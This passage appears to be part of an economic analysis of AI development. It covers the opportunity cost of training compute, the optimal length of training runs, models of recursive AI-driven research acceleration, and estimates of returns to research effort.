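The developer should stop training when spending $2 million on another million chip-hours would add half a unit of capability. It reaches that point at 100 million chip-hours, after spending $200 million and raising capability by 100 units.

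Now suppose the current model is twice as capable, at 200. The best amount of training depends on where the chips come from.

| Current capability | Source of chips | Cost per chip-hour | Chip-hours used | Total cost | Gain in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Any | $2 | 100 million | $200 million | 100 |
| 200 | Rented at an unchanged price | $2 | 200 million | $400 million | 200 |
| 200 | Taken from customers who would pay $3 | $3 | 89 million | $267 million | 133 |
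| 200 | Taken from customers who would pay $4 | $4 | 50 million | $200 million | 100 |

If the developer can rent as many chips as it wants at $2, it should train twice as much as before, because the better model makes training more productive and nothing offsets that gain.

If every chip has to be diverted from serving paying customers, and they pay twice as much for the better model's work, neutrality is fully restored. Like the worker who has twice the skill and spends half as much time learning, the developer uses half as many chip-hours, gives up the same $200 million and gains the same 100 units.

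The middle case of $3 is probably more realistic. A developer that turns customers away will usually turn away those who would pay least, so what it gives up rises by less than the model's capability. Buying more chips also weakens neutrality, but takes time. Since Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, the trade-off between training and serving customers should be sharpest within that period.

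All of this assumes that a better current model makes training more productive. If it doesn't, and customers would still pay $4, the developer should use only 25 million chip-hours and would gain 50 units. Improving the model would then make the developer train less. This is Ben-Porath's limiting case, in which skill raises people's earnings but doesn't help them learn. It may fit pre-training better than reinforcement learning, because in pre-training weak and strong models seem to gain about the same from a tenfold increase in compute.

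Stronger demand increases training less when chips are scarce. If customers of the earlier model with a capability of 100 become willing to pay twice as much for the same work, each unit of capability gained is worth $8 million. With chips rented at $2 an hour, the developer should now use 400 million chip-hours for training, four times as many as before. If the chips must instead be diverted from serving customers, the revenue lost per chip-hour also doubles, to $4, and the best amount of training stays at 100 million chip-hours.

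Ben-Porath found the same for people. If learning takes only time, higher pay for skill doesn't make anyone learn more, because it raises the value and the cost of learning equally. Higher pay encourages learning only if people also use purchased inputs whose price hasn't risen as much.

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check of strict neutrality, under which a company with a fixed supply of chips would use a smaller share of them for training as its models improved. Anthropic's models improved over the year to the first half of 2026, but it spent a larger share of its compute budget on training, research and internal use than a year earlier, despite being short of compute. Its chip supply grew over that time, but it could have used the new chips to serve customers, and it put most of them into research. It must have expected either that each chip-hour of research would achieve more than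 before, or that future capability had become more valuable compared with current sales. Competition could have made future capability more valuable even if AI gave no help with research.

Customers may provide useful data as well as money. A released model's weights don't change as it works, but a developer can learn from how people use the model and, where it has permission, train on their conversations. Keane's point about experience then applies to chips. A developer that takes a chip away from customers loses their payments and also whatever it would have learned from serving them.

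### Comparing the cost with later earnings

Becker's test also applies to AI. A developer should pay for training only if the discounted value of the extra earnings covers the cost, including what the scarce chips could have earned in other uses. The calculation still includes depreciation, but for AI this comes from competition rather than forgetting.

The advantage from a better model also erodes much faster than human skill. With interest of 5 per cent a year and deterioration of 3 per cent a year, a worker's skill would be worth 12.5 years of its current earnings if the worker never retired. If the margin from a better model shrinks by 15 per cent a month and the developer discounts at 10 per cent a year, the improvement is worth only about 6.4 months of its initial margin. Interest makes little difference here, since the figure would be 6.7 months without it.

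Rapid obsolescence also limits dynamic complementarity. A developer that counts only the current model's sales will undervalue training whose methods and data also help with later models, while one that assumes every benefit will last will overvalue it.

Early losses can be misleading for both workers and AI developers. Becker notes that trainees may have very low or even negative incomes while they train, although they will earn more than average over their lives. Amodei similarly describes a company that reports a loss because it is paying for a larger model. In both cases, the investment may still pay off despite the early loss, but describing the spending as an investment does not guarantee that it will.

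The opportunity cost of chips can determine whether a training run is worthwhile. Suppose a run takes 100 million chip-hours and would add $40 million to the developer's margin in the first month. The improvement is worth 6.4 months of that initial margin, or about $255 million. The run is worthwhile if the developer can rent the chips for $2 an hour, or $200 million in total. But if customers would have paid $4 an hour for the same chips, the developer gives up $400 million and ends up about $145 million worse off.

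## How does the time that training takes limit its returns?

The Chinchilla formula doesn't account for how long a training run lasts. Chips and training methods improve during the run, and a developer that started early may be stuck with older ones. Training time also matters across generations of models, because a new model can't help with research until its training has finished.

### The best length for a single run

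Suppose a developer has a fixed sum to spend on chips and a fixed release date. It buys the chips and chooses its training methods on the day the run starts, and keeps both until the end. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate of g a year, a run of L years that ends on the release date yields

effective compute ∝ L × e^(−gL)

A longer training run gives the chips more time to calculate, but it has to start earlier, with older chips and methods. Adding a day to a run of L days increases the calculating time by a proportion of 1/L, while starting a day earlier reduces what the run achieves in that time by a proportion of g. Lengthening the run is worthwhile until 1/L falls to g, so the best length is 1/g days.

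Faster progress shortens the best run. The rate of progress, g, is the natural logarithm of the yearly improvement factor. If chips and methods together improve threefold a year, g is about 1.10 and the best run lasts 0.91 years, or about 11 months. If they improve twelvefold, g is about 2.48 and the best run lasts about 5 months.

| Length of run | Effective compute at 3-fold progress a year | Effective compute at 12-fold progress a year |
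|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 57% of the best | 91% of the best |
| 5 months | 79% | 100% |
| 11 months | 100% | 63% |
| 18 months | 86% | 24% |

A run that is too short loses surprisingly little. At threefold progress, a five-month run gets 21 per cent less effective compute than a run of the best length. That is a loss of about 1.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), at the earlier slope of 6.5 points per natural-log unit, and the chips are free for the other six months. An 18-month run at twelvefold progress is far too long and loses more than 9 points.

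g should include only improvements that a developer can't adopt during the run. Better post-training methods, for example, don't justify shortening pre-training, because the developer can apply them afterwards.

### The value of waiting

Anyone buying equipment that will soon be outdated faces the same choice, because waiting gets them more for their money but leaves less time to use it. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a half-joking paper from 1999, considers a job of fixed size rather than a fixed deadline. It assumes that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, which means it grows by a factor of e (about 2.72) every 26 months. At that rate, the fastest way to finish a calculation that would take 48 months on today's computer is to wait 16 months, then buy a faster computer and run it for 26, for a total of 42 months.

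*Simulations* (2012) presents the rule as a race between two research groups. The group that starts first wins if the calculation takes less than about 26 months (2.17 years), which is again 1/g. If it takes longer, a group that waits for a faster computer can finish first.

AI developers' customers also have reasons to wait. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can deploy AI throughout its business now, run a small pilot, or do nothing yet. The prospect of better models makes AI more attractive but can make full deployment today less attractive than waiting. This is most likely when the installed system would be hard to upgrade piece by piece. Waiting loses its appeal when deployment earns a lot immediately or teaches the firm things it couldn't learn otherwise. A developer's small experiments resemble the pilot, because much of what the developer learns from them is still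 useful if it starts the large training run later.

### Epoch AI's estimates of the longest useful run

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) derived several versions of the 1/g rule for AI in *The longest training run*. They put annual growth rates at 0.28 for chip performance per dollar, 0.54 for algorithmic efficiency and 1.03 for training budgets. A rising budget is another reason to wait, because a developer that starts later can buy more chips.

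| What improves over time | Longest useful run |
|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years |
| Chips and methods | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budget | 9.1 months |
| Chips, methods and budget | 6.5 months |
| Chips, methods and budget, with new chips added during the run | 10.2 months |

The figure in the last row, which Epoch AI added in May 2026, is higher than the one above it because a developer that can add chips during a run needn't wait for a larger budget. The developer still has to choose its methods at the start. Sevilla and colleagues expected real runs to be shorter than all these figures because uncertainty makes long commitments riskier and hardware fails. Meta's logbook for its OPT model records that failures kept the company from training for more than a day or two at a stretch.

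In July 2025, Epoch AI repeated the calculation with newer figures, a factor of 3 a year for algorithms and 1.35 for chips. It estimated that the best length for a training run was 8.6 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 6.1 to 14.2. Training runs for leading language models had been getting longer by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI forecast that they would reach the limit and stop lengthening around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

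If training runs stop getting longer, training compute will grow more slowly unless developers add chips faster. Without the factor of 1.4 a year from longer runs, long-run compute growth would fall from 4–5x a year to about 3–3.5x. That would slow the growth of the ECI by roughly 2 points a year.

The rule poorly describes how developers decide. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* compares it with 95 past runs. The longest lasted six months, which exceeded only the strictest version of the limit, which was 5.4 months at the time. But the average run used a type of chip that was two and a half years old, with about half the performance per dollar of the best available. Developers carefully timing their purchases would not have used such old chips. New chips also arrive only every year or two, so waiting a few months often gains nothing. And chips remain useful after a run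 ends.

Epoch AI replies that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing later. It still regards about a year as an upper limit. A developer that also cares about releasing early will choose a shorter run than one that cares only about compute per dollar, so the rule can be a valid limit even if nobody uses it to plan.

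The best ECI score has lately risen by about 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month. On a fixed set of chips, the fifth month of a training run increases total compute by a quarter and, by a rough calculation, adds about 1.5 points to the model's score. The sixth month adds only about 1.2, so from then on the model falls further behind the frontier each month, even though it is still improving.

Progress in pre-training may have sped up since Epoch AI made its forecast. OpenAI has published the loss of 13 of its base models (models before post-training) on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Larger runs explain some of this, so the figures don't give a value for g. Mowshowitz,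 in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the sample is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. If better methods do explain most of the change, the best length for a training run is now well below 8.6 months. It would be 4.6 months if methods improved by a factor of 10 a year and chips by a factor of 1.35.

### Ord's theorem on successive rounds

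So far, g has come from outside. If AI does part of the research, each new model speeds up work on the next, and what matters is how long each round takes. Economists often describe this feedback with a continuous equation such as

growth of A per year = k × A^p

where A is the capability or efficiency of AI and k is a constant. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is greater than 1, A reaches infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a *singularity*. Few people take the infinity literally. They use the equation because it may describe a long stretch of progress before some limit takes over.

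Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that a continuous equation leaves out a delay by letting every gain, however small, contribute to further gains at once. In practice, a better training method has to go through experiments, a training run and deployment before the resulting model can help find the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the *generation time*.

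With k equal to 1 and p equal to 2, the continuous equation takes A from 1 to infinity in one year. If a delay means that the same gain, A², arrives in a single step once a year, A is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three and 1,806 after four. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is finite on every date because only a finite number of rounds fit in before it and each adds a finite amount.

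Under Ord's theorem, rounds of varying length lead to a singularity when they meet two conditions, both of which are required. The first is that the generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit in before some date. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the philosopher's paradoxes about dividing a journey into endless steps. The second, which Ord calls the boundlessness condition, is that the total gains grow without limit.

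Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, gave an example in 1985 that meets both. If AI does the work of doubling computer speeds, and faster computers make the AI work faster, successive doublings could take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, and all of them would fit into 4 years. The rounds have to shrink fast enough for their total time to stay finite. If they take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, with the nth taking 12/n, ten rounds take 35 months and a hundred take 62. That total grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if every round brings an enormous gain. If the total stays finite, the same small gain in every round is enough to produce one.

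Real training runs probably can't become arbitrarily short. Suppose each round doubles capability, and the first three rounds take 12, 6 and 3 months, with every later round also taking 3 months.

| Round | Ends in month, if lengths keep halving | Ends in month, with a three-month floor | Capability after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 4 |
| 3 | 21 | 21 | 8 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 24 | 16 |
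| 5 | 23.3 | 27 | 32 |
| 8 | 23.9 | 36 | 256 |

Without a minimum generation time, capability goes to infinity in month 24, but with one it is only 16 times its starting level by then and grows 16-fold every year afterwards. The minimum stops rounds from getting shorter but doesn't change the gain per round. If each round added a fixed amount, capability would eventually grow linearly. If the proportional gain kept increasing from round to round, growth would keep speeding up despite the minimum. A minimum generation time therefore rules out a singularity but not self-sustaining acceleration, which depends on how quickly research gets harder.

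Ord expects some floor of this kind. The loops in AI development range from decades for a new way of making chips, to months for better pre-training, to seconds for changes to the software around a model (its *scaffold*). An AI agent could rewrite its own scaffold very often, but the gains would probably run out soon if the model itself didn't change. Ord finds it plausible that growth would be exponential at human speed, speed up as AI shortened the loop, settle into a much faster exponential at the floor, and finally level off.

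Shrinking *doubling times*, which are easier to measure than generation times, don't indicate a singularity. If each round multiplies capability by more than the last, doubling times can fall towards zero while every round still takes a year. Likewise, growth of 10, 20 and then 30 per cent a month is faster than exponential, but it never reaches infinity if the pattern continues. Whether progress is faster than exponential also depends on the scale. For example, it can be faster than exponential on the exponential of the ECI but not on the ECI itself, which is the logarithm of that scale. A singularity on either scale would occur on both at the same date.

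Much slower growth could still be hard for society to handle. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further speed-up, each year would bring ten years of progress at the human pace.

### Can developers avoid long retraining?

A developer can use better methods to finish training sooner as well as to train a better model. Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), give the example of a 30-fold gain in training efficiency. The developer could use a factor of 3 to cut a two-month run to 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to make the model more capable. They also expect faster progress to make early completion more valuable, since a model would become outdated sooner, and the 1/g rule gives the same result.

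Davidson, in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimates how much retraining would slow the acceleration of AI progress. He assumes that AI has taken over all AI research and that, without retraining, software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. With retraining, it would have to double about six times, because the developer uses the extra doubling to halve the length of its training runs. That is a small delay. But if one doubling had been enough without retraining, two would be needed with it, so retraining matters most in scenarios where progress would otherwise accelerate fastest.

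Davidson also built a simple simulation in which algorithms become twice as efficient every month, about ten times today's pace. The developer puts half its compute into research and half into continual retraining. The table gives the number of months until efficiency goes to infinity in the simulation.

| Doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
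|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining roughly doubles the time if runs are already short and triples it if they still take 100 days. Which applies depends on how suddenly full automation arrives. When efficiency doubles every month, 1/g is about 44 days, so a developer that saw the change coming would already have shortened its runs, while one taken by surprise would still have a model from a 100-day run.

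Davidson describes the work as a rough research note, and it leaves out the minimum retraining time that Ord thinks likely. Efficiency can go to infinity in the simulation only because retraining can become arbitrarily fast, so the last part of each scenario is less credible than the first. There are practical obstacles even before that, since a run that needs half the compute takes half as long only if the developer can still keep all its chips busy.

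Developers can also keep improving a model after its main training run. OpenAI's published losses suggest that this worked well for several years. Mowshowitz notes that the losses show little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress over that time came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as an exception because of its size.

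Anthropic may do the same over shorter periods. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs*, a blogger's analysis, tested models on events from particular days to find where their knowledge stopped. For all of Anthropic's models from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, it stopped at about the end of December 2025, which would fit a single pre-training run behind several releases. The blogger warns that this explanation is speculation. If it is right, researchers can use a gain from post-training without waiting for another pre-training run.

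How far this can go is uncertain. In Khatri and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, each method brought a given starting model towards a ceiling, so a developer that has used up the gains from one base model needs a better method or a new base model. The rapid fall in OpenAI's losses since early 2026 also suggests that pre-training is again contributing a good deal, which would make the length of those runs matter more. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that runs can take three months or more, but they found no direct evidence on how much such slow processes would hold back progress. They mention post-training and more efficient training as workarounds but consider it unclear how far these would help.

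### A model with a delay in the feedback

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, keeps the continuous equation but makes today's research depend on what AI could do some time ago. In words,

rate of progress = basic research speed × ease of further progress × help from AI as it was τ years ago

The delay τ is the total time between an improvement in capability and its effect on research. Burtsev then considers a small extra improvement, which helps produce later improvements but also uses up some of the easier discoveries. Burtsev compares the two effects using a number R, and the extra improvement grows over time if R is greater than 1.

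Even then, it can't grow faster than ln(R) ÷ τ, which means multiplying by R once per delay τ. If R is 1.5 and the delay is six months, the limit is 1.5², or 2.25-fold a year. If the delay is three months, the limit is about 5-fold a year. More chips or researchers bring growth closer to the limit but don't raise it.

The effect is largest when research is fast. Suppose R is 1.5 and the ease of further progress would fall 2.7-fold in a year without help from AI. Solving Burtsev's equation for that case gives the first row of this table.

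| Speed of research | Yearly growth of an extra improvement, no delay | Yearly growth, six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Starting speed | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Ten times faster | 148-fold | 2.0-fold |
| No limit on speed | no limit | 2.25-fold |

These rates describe small changes around an existing path, but a single round can still bring a large gain. In Burtsev's simulation, going from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability across many tasks, to much stronger artificial superintelligence takes 72 years without feedback and 0.45 years with the strongest feedback. Because 0.45 years is shorter than the simulation's six-month delay, most of this step takes place before the AI that reached AGI can contribute to research. A delay limits how often gains can build on one another, but not how much research earlier models can do in the meantime.

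Burtsev doesn't offer these dates as forecasts. He placed AGI halfway to an assumed limit on capability and chose the baseline so that AGI would arrive in 2050, in line with expert surveys. No one has measured the strength of the feedback or how fast research gets harder, so he picked values that produce different kinds of growth. The six-month delay is an assumption too, and the main simulations hold it fixed even though developers would have good reason to shorten it. Of these quantities, the delay may be the easiest to get better data on. Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning.

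## When can AI research by AI outrun diminishing returns?

Burtsev had to assume both how strongly AI speeds up research and how quickly research gets harder. Economists relate the two with a formula from Charles Jones's 1995 paper on economic growth, and several groups have tried to estimate its parameters from the history of software.

### The Jones model

Applied to AI, Jones's formula is

increase in A per year = θ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

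A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the amount of research labour and θ is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = θ × L^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ determines how much faster research goes when more people work at the same time. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. Economists usually assume a lower value, because researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast.

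The exponent β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29 per cent. To keep the growth rate constant, a developer would need about 1.8 times as many researchers after each doubling. More generally, growth is steady when

growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of L = λ ÷ β

The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β, which is 1.2 in this example. When effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort doubles as often as current effort does, so r is also the number of times A doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort.

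With a fixed number of researchers and a positive β, growth keeps slowing. Jones suggested that technology had nevertheless grown exponentially because it allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers. Ord also cites a 1993 study by Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. Larger populations produced more ideas, which allowed the population to grow further. A similar feedback loop could run much faster with AI, because developers can add AI researchers without waiting for a new generation to grow up.

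### When AI does all the research

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If doubling A lets those chips do twice as much research, L is proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

where k is a constant. Each doubling of A doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also makes the next ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal and slows down if λ is smaller. The threshold is therefore λ/β = 1, or r = 1.

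The assumption that L, the effective number of researchers, is proportional to A is exactly right if A measures how efficiently a trained model runs, because halving the compute per task lets the same chips run twice as many copies. But A usually measures training efficiency, and better training methods produce a more capable model rather than more copies. Chan and colleagues assume that L still rises in proportion to A, but acknowledge that this is questionable.

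How high r must be for growth to speed up depends on this assumption. Epoch AI models the trade-off between training and inference as output ∝ I × T^c, where I is inference compute and T is training compute. A gain in training efficiency (A) has the same effect as extra training compute, so L is proportional to A^c and growth speeds up only if r × c is greater than 1. This means r must exceed 2 if c is 0.5, but only 0.5 if c is 2. Epoch AI puts c at around 1.

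Even then, the model only describes growth in the amount of AI labour. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" and points out that AI could also do research to make itself more intelligent. He therefore regards the model as something of a lower bound on what could happen.

Authors define r differently. Most use it for λ/β, while Ord uses it for the whole exponent on A, 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, λ/β is 2 and Ord's r is 1.3. Both versions exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, so either shows whether growth speeds up. But an r of 1.3 means much faster acceleration in Ord's paper than in most others.

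### How quickly does growth speed up or slow down?

The threshold gives the direction of change but says little about its speed. Solving the equation for the time it takes the growth rate to reach m times its initial level gives

time = (1 − 1/m) ÷ ((λ − β) × initial growth rate)

The table assumes that λ is 0.6 and that A initially grows threefold a year, which is a continuous growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.10.

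| r | β | Change in growth rate per doubling of A | Result | Total rise in A by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | +23% | ten times faster after 2.7 years | 2,150-fold |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | +7% | ten times faster after 8.2 years | 10-billion-fold |
| 1 | 0.6 | none | always threefold a year | – |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | −10% | half as fast after 6.1 years | 100-fold |

The second row is hard to believe. If A rose 10-billion-fold, a training run that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 10¹⁶, which one H100 chip could do in less than a minute. Methods may well reach a limit before then, so an r slightly above 1 might not produce a dramatic acceleration.

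Progress continues even when r is slightly below 1. In the last row, algorithms become 100 times as efficient in six years, and A is still growing by a factor of about 1.7 a year at the end.

How quickly growth accelerates depends on the gap between λ and β as well as their ratio, r. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.15, r is still 2, but growth takes 5.5 years to become ten times faster, and A has to rise more than 4-million-fold. Forecasts therefore need a value for λ, even though r alone determines whether growth speeds up at all.

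In the first row, A goes to infinity less than four months after growth becomes ten times faster. Ord shows that this result depends on the form of the equation. In Jones's formula, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by the same factor. If each doubling instead added a fixed amount to the growth rate, A could rise from 10 to 100, 10,000 and 100 million in successive years without ever reaching infinity. The historical data can't show which form would apply after full automation.

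### A condition for partial automation

While people still do some of the research, L isn't proportional to A. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition by tracing a small gain in algorithmic efficiency through the feedback loop. Suppose A rises by 1 per cent.

- Capability rises by b per cent.
- The more capable AI raises research effort by a × b per cent, where a is the percentage rise in effort from 1 per cent more capability.
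- The extra effort raises the yearly increase in A by λ × a × b per cent.
- The higher level of A also changes that yearly increase directly, by 1 − β per cent.

Growth speeds up if the yearly increase in A rises by more than the 1 per cent that A itself has risen:

1 − β + λ × a × b > 1

Subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β gives

r × a × b > 1

All three factors are elasticities. If AI does all the research and L is proportional to A, a × b equals 1 and the condition reduces to r > 1. When AI does only part of the research, a is smaller, so r must be larger to meet the condition.

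Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. They put b at about 6.5, with capability defined as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Growth would therefore speed up if a were greater than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so one more ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. They roughly estimate that AI has so far added less than that.

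The other formula, a = γ × S, indicates how far automation would have to go. S is the share of research spending that goes to inference, and γ is 0.15 to 0.3. If γ is 0.3, inference must take just over 50 per cent of research spending to meet the condition. If γ is 0.15, even 100 per cent isn't quite enough, so full automation wouldn't produce self-sustaining acceleration unless r were greater than 1.

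The calculation is also sensitive to r. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, as in Anson Ho's guess, while effort has tripled, r is about 2.1 and one ECI point needs to add only 7 per cent to research effort. If efficiency has tripled while effort has grown fivefold, r is about 0.7 and the requirement rises to about 23 per cent.

AI research by AI may outrun diminishing returns only for a time. Suppose training takes 100 units of compute, split equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total to 55 units. A further tenfold improvement cuts it only to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

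Better inference methods add a second feedback loop that the condition leaves out. They let the same chips run more AI researchers, which can then improve both training and inference. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of the two loops add up, so together they could produce self-sustaining acceleration even if the training loop were too weak to do so alone.

Only the ability to do AI research matters in either loop. AI could quickly get better at making training more efficient, where a program can measure success, while improving more slowly at other work.

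### What values of r have researchers found?

For whole economies, r seems to be low. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* cites an estimate of 0.32 for the United States from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, and reports 0.25 from a repeat of the calculation. At 0.32, research effort has to increase almost ninefold for productivity to double.

Software may have higher returns, but the data are poor. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares four methods of estimating r. The simplest divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort, which is accurate only if growth has been steady. Linear regression can use a whole series of measurements. The other two methods add random fluctuations to Jones's formula. Maximum likelihood finds the values of λ and β that make the observed history most probable,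 and works best with plenty of data. Bayesian inference starts from a wide range of plausible values and narrows it using whatever data exist, even a single growth rate.

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers measure how much each change improves its playing strength, and Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. It measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes. The resulting r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is slightly below the threshold of 1, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

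Even for Stockfish, the number of tests is an imperfect measure of effort, because tests run on computers and their number could rise without anyone doing more thinking. An AI workforce on a fixed stock of chips, by contrast, would do much more thinking but have no more compute for tests.

Epoch AI also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software, SAT solvers and linear programming solvers. It measured effort by counting the people who published papers in each field. The median estimate of r was above 1 in all four, but none of the results was statistically significant. The only data on progress in each field was an average growth rate, so the Bayesian estimate used a single data point and depended heavily on the initial assumptions. Epoch AI gives more weight to its estimate for Stockfish.

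Chan and colleagues rely on newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which also use the number of authors and cover three subfields of AI research. The central values of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third excludes 1.

In a study for Forethought, Eth and Davidson compared the growth of efficiency with the growth in the number of human researchers. For language models, one estimate they considered was that training efficiency doubled about every 8 months. Another was that the price of running a model of given quality halved about every 3.6 months. The first estimate leaves out post-training, while the second includes savings from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They chose a doubling time of 6 months as a compromise. At that rate, efficiency quadruples each year, so r exceeds 1 if research effort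 grew less than fourfold each year. They concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than effort.

| Area | Measure of effort | r | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Research spending, adjusted for wages | 0.25 or 0.32 | Epoch AI, Bloom and colleagues |
| Stockfish | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) | Epoch AI |
| Four other areas of software | Authors of papers | Medians above 1, none significant | Epoch AI |
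| Three subfields of AI | Authors of papers | 1.2 to 1.9 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | Developers' staff and compute | about 1 | Cunningham and colleagues |

These estimates aren't independent. Eth and Davidson drew heavily on Epoch AI's results, and Ho worked on both the 2024 survey and the newer estimates. Several studies that find an r above 1 are therefore weaker evidence than they would be with separate data and methods.

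### Why the same history fits different values of r

Estimates of r depend on whose work counts as research effort. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If the number of language-model specialists also triples, r is 1. If we instead count all AI researchers, and their number grows by 50 per cent a year, the same progress gives an r of 2.7. Counting only specialists leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas language-model developers use, but counting all AI researchers includes many whose work has nothing to do with language models. In a young field, the number of specialists often grows much faster than the broader count because it starts from a small base.

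Erdil and colleagues propose that any measure of effort should, at a minimum, explain progress better than the assumption that effort makes no difference (λ = 0). Many measures fail this test because progress and effort have both grown so smoothly that their ups and downs reveal little about how effort affects progress. Failing the test therefore doesn't mean that research is useless.

A more serious problem is that computing power grew at the same time as the number of researchers. Suppose that each year researchers double, experimental compute quadruples and algorithmic efficiency triples. An analyst who counts only researchers gets an r of 1.6. Now suppose that research effort is actually

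researchers^0.4 × compute^0.6

It then triples each year, so r is about 1. But if AI increases only labour and compute stays fixed, each extra 1 per cent of labour raises effort by 0.4 per cent. The r that applies to AI labour is therefore 0.4, a quarter of the analyst's estimate.

Both analyses fit any period of steady growth equally well, so more years of the same data wouldn't settle which was right. That would require periods in which the number of researchers and the amount of compute changed at different rates, or experiments that varied one while holding the other fixed. Figures on how developers divide their research budgets would also help, since spending shares indicate what the exponents might be.

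Some improvements, such as the switch to the Transformer, also work only because training runs have become larger. Chan and colleagues point out that crediting all this progress to research makes the estimate of r too high for a future in which compute stops growing.

Other omissions could make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out post-training and the software around a model. They also treat a more capable model as equivalent to more researchers, but even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to do what one brilliant researcher can. If so, capability gains add more to research effort than these estimates assume.

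The estimate of r also depends on how output is measured. Jones's formula suits a measure that should grow exponentially when effort does. Algorithmic efficiency has behaved roughly like that, but the ECI has risen by a fairly steady number of points each year, so using raw ECI scores in the formula would give a very different and misleading r.

The evidence therefore doesn't establish whether r is above or below 1 for AI labour working with fixed compute. Most of the central estimates for AI are above 1, but most of them count authors and leave out compute.

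### Simulations of fully automated research

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate what happens after AI has taken over all research at a developer whose compute stays fixed. They define full automation as the ability to replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Their version of the model separates labour from compute:

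research effort ∝ labour^α × compute^(1 − α)

With compute fixed, r becomes λ × α ÷ β. They ran the simulation many times with different values for three main parameters.

| Parameter | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2-fold to 32-fold | 8-fold |
| r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Remaining improvement before software reaches its limit | 10⁶-fold to 10¹⁶-fold | about 10¹⁰-fold |

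The initial speed-up is how much faster research becomes when AI takes over than it was from 2020 to 2024. Davidson and Houlden estimated it from surveys of AI researchers, a list of specific gains that automation could bring, and a simple model. Their estimate of the limit is largely guesswork. They estimate that training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matches the efficiency of human learning, then add further gains that might come from better data and learning methods.

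In about 60 per cent of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress took place within one year, and in about 20 per cent at least ten years did. The same amounts of progress took place within four months in about 40 and 10 per cent of the simulations. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from compute, so making three years of total progress in one year without more compute requires six years' worth of software progress.

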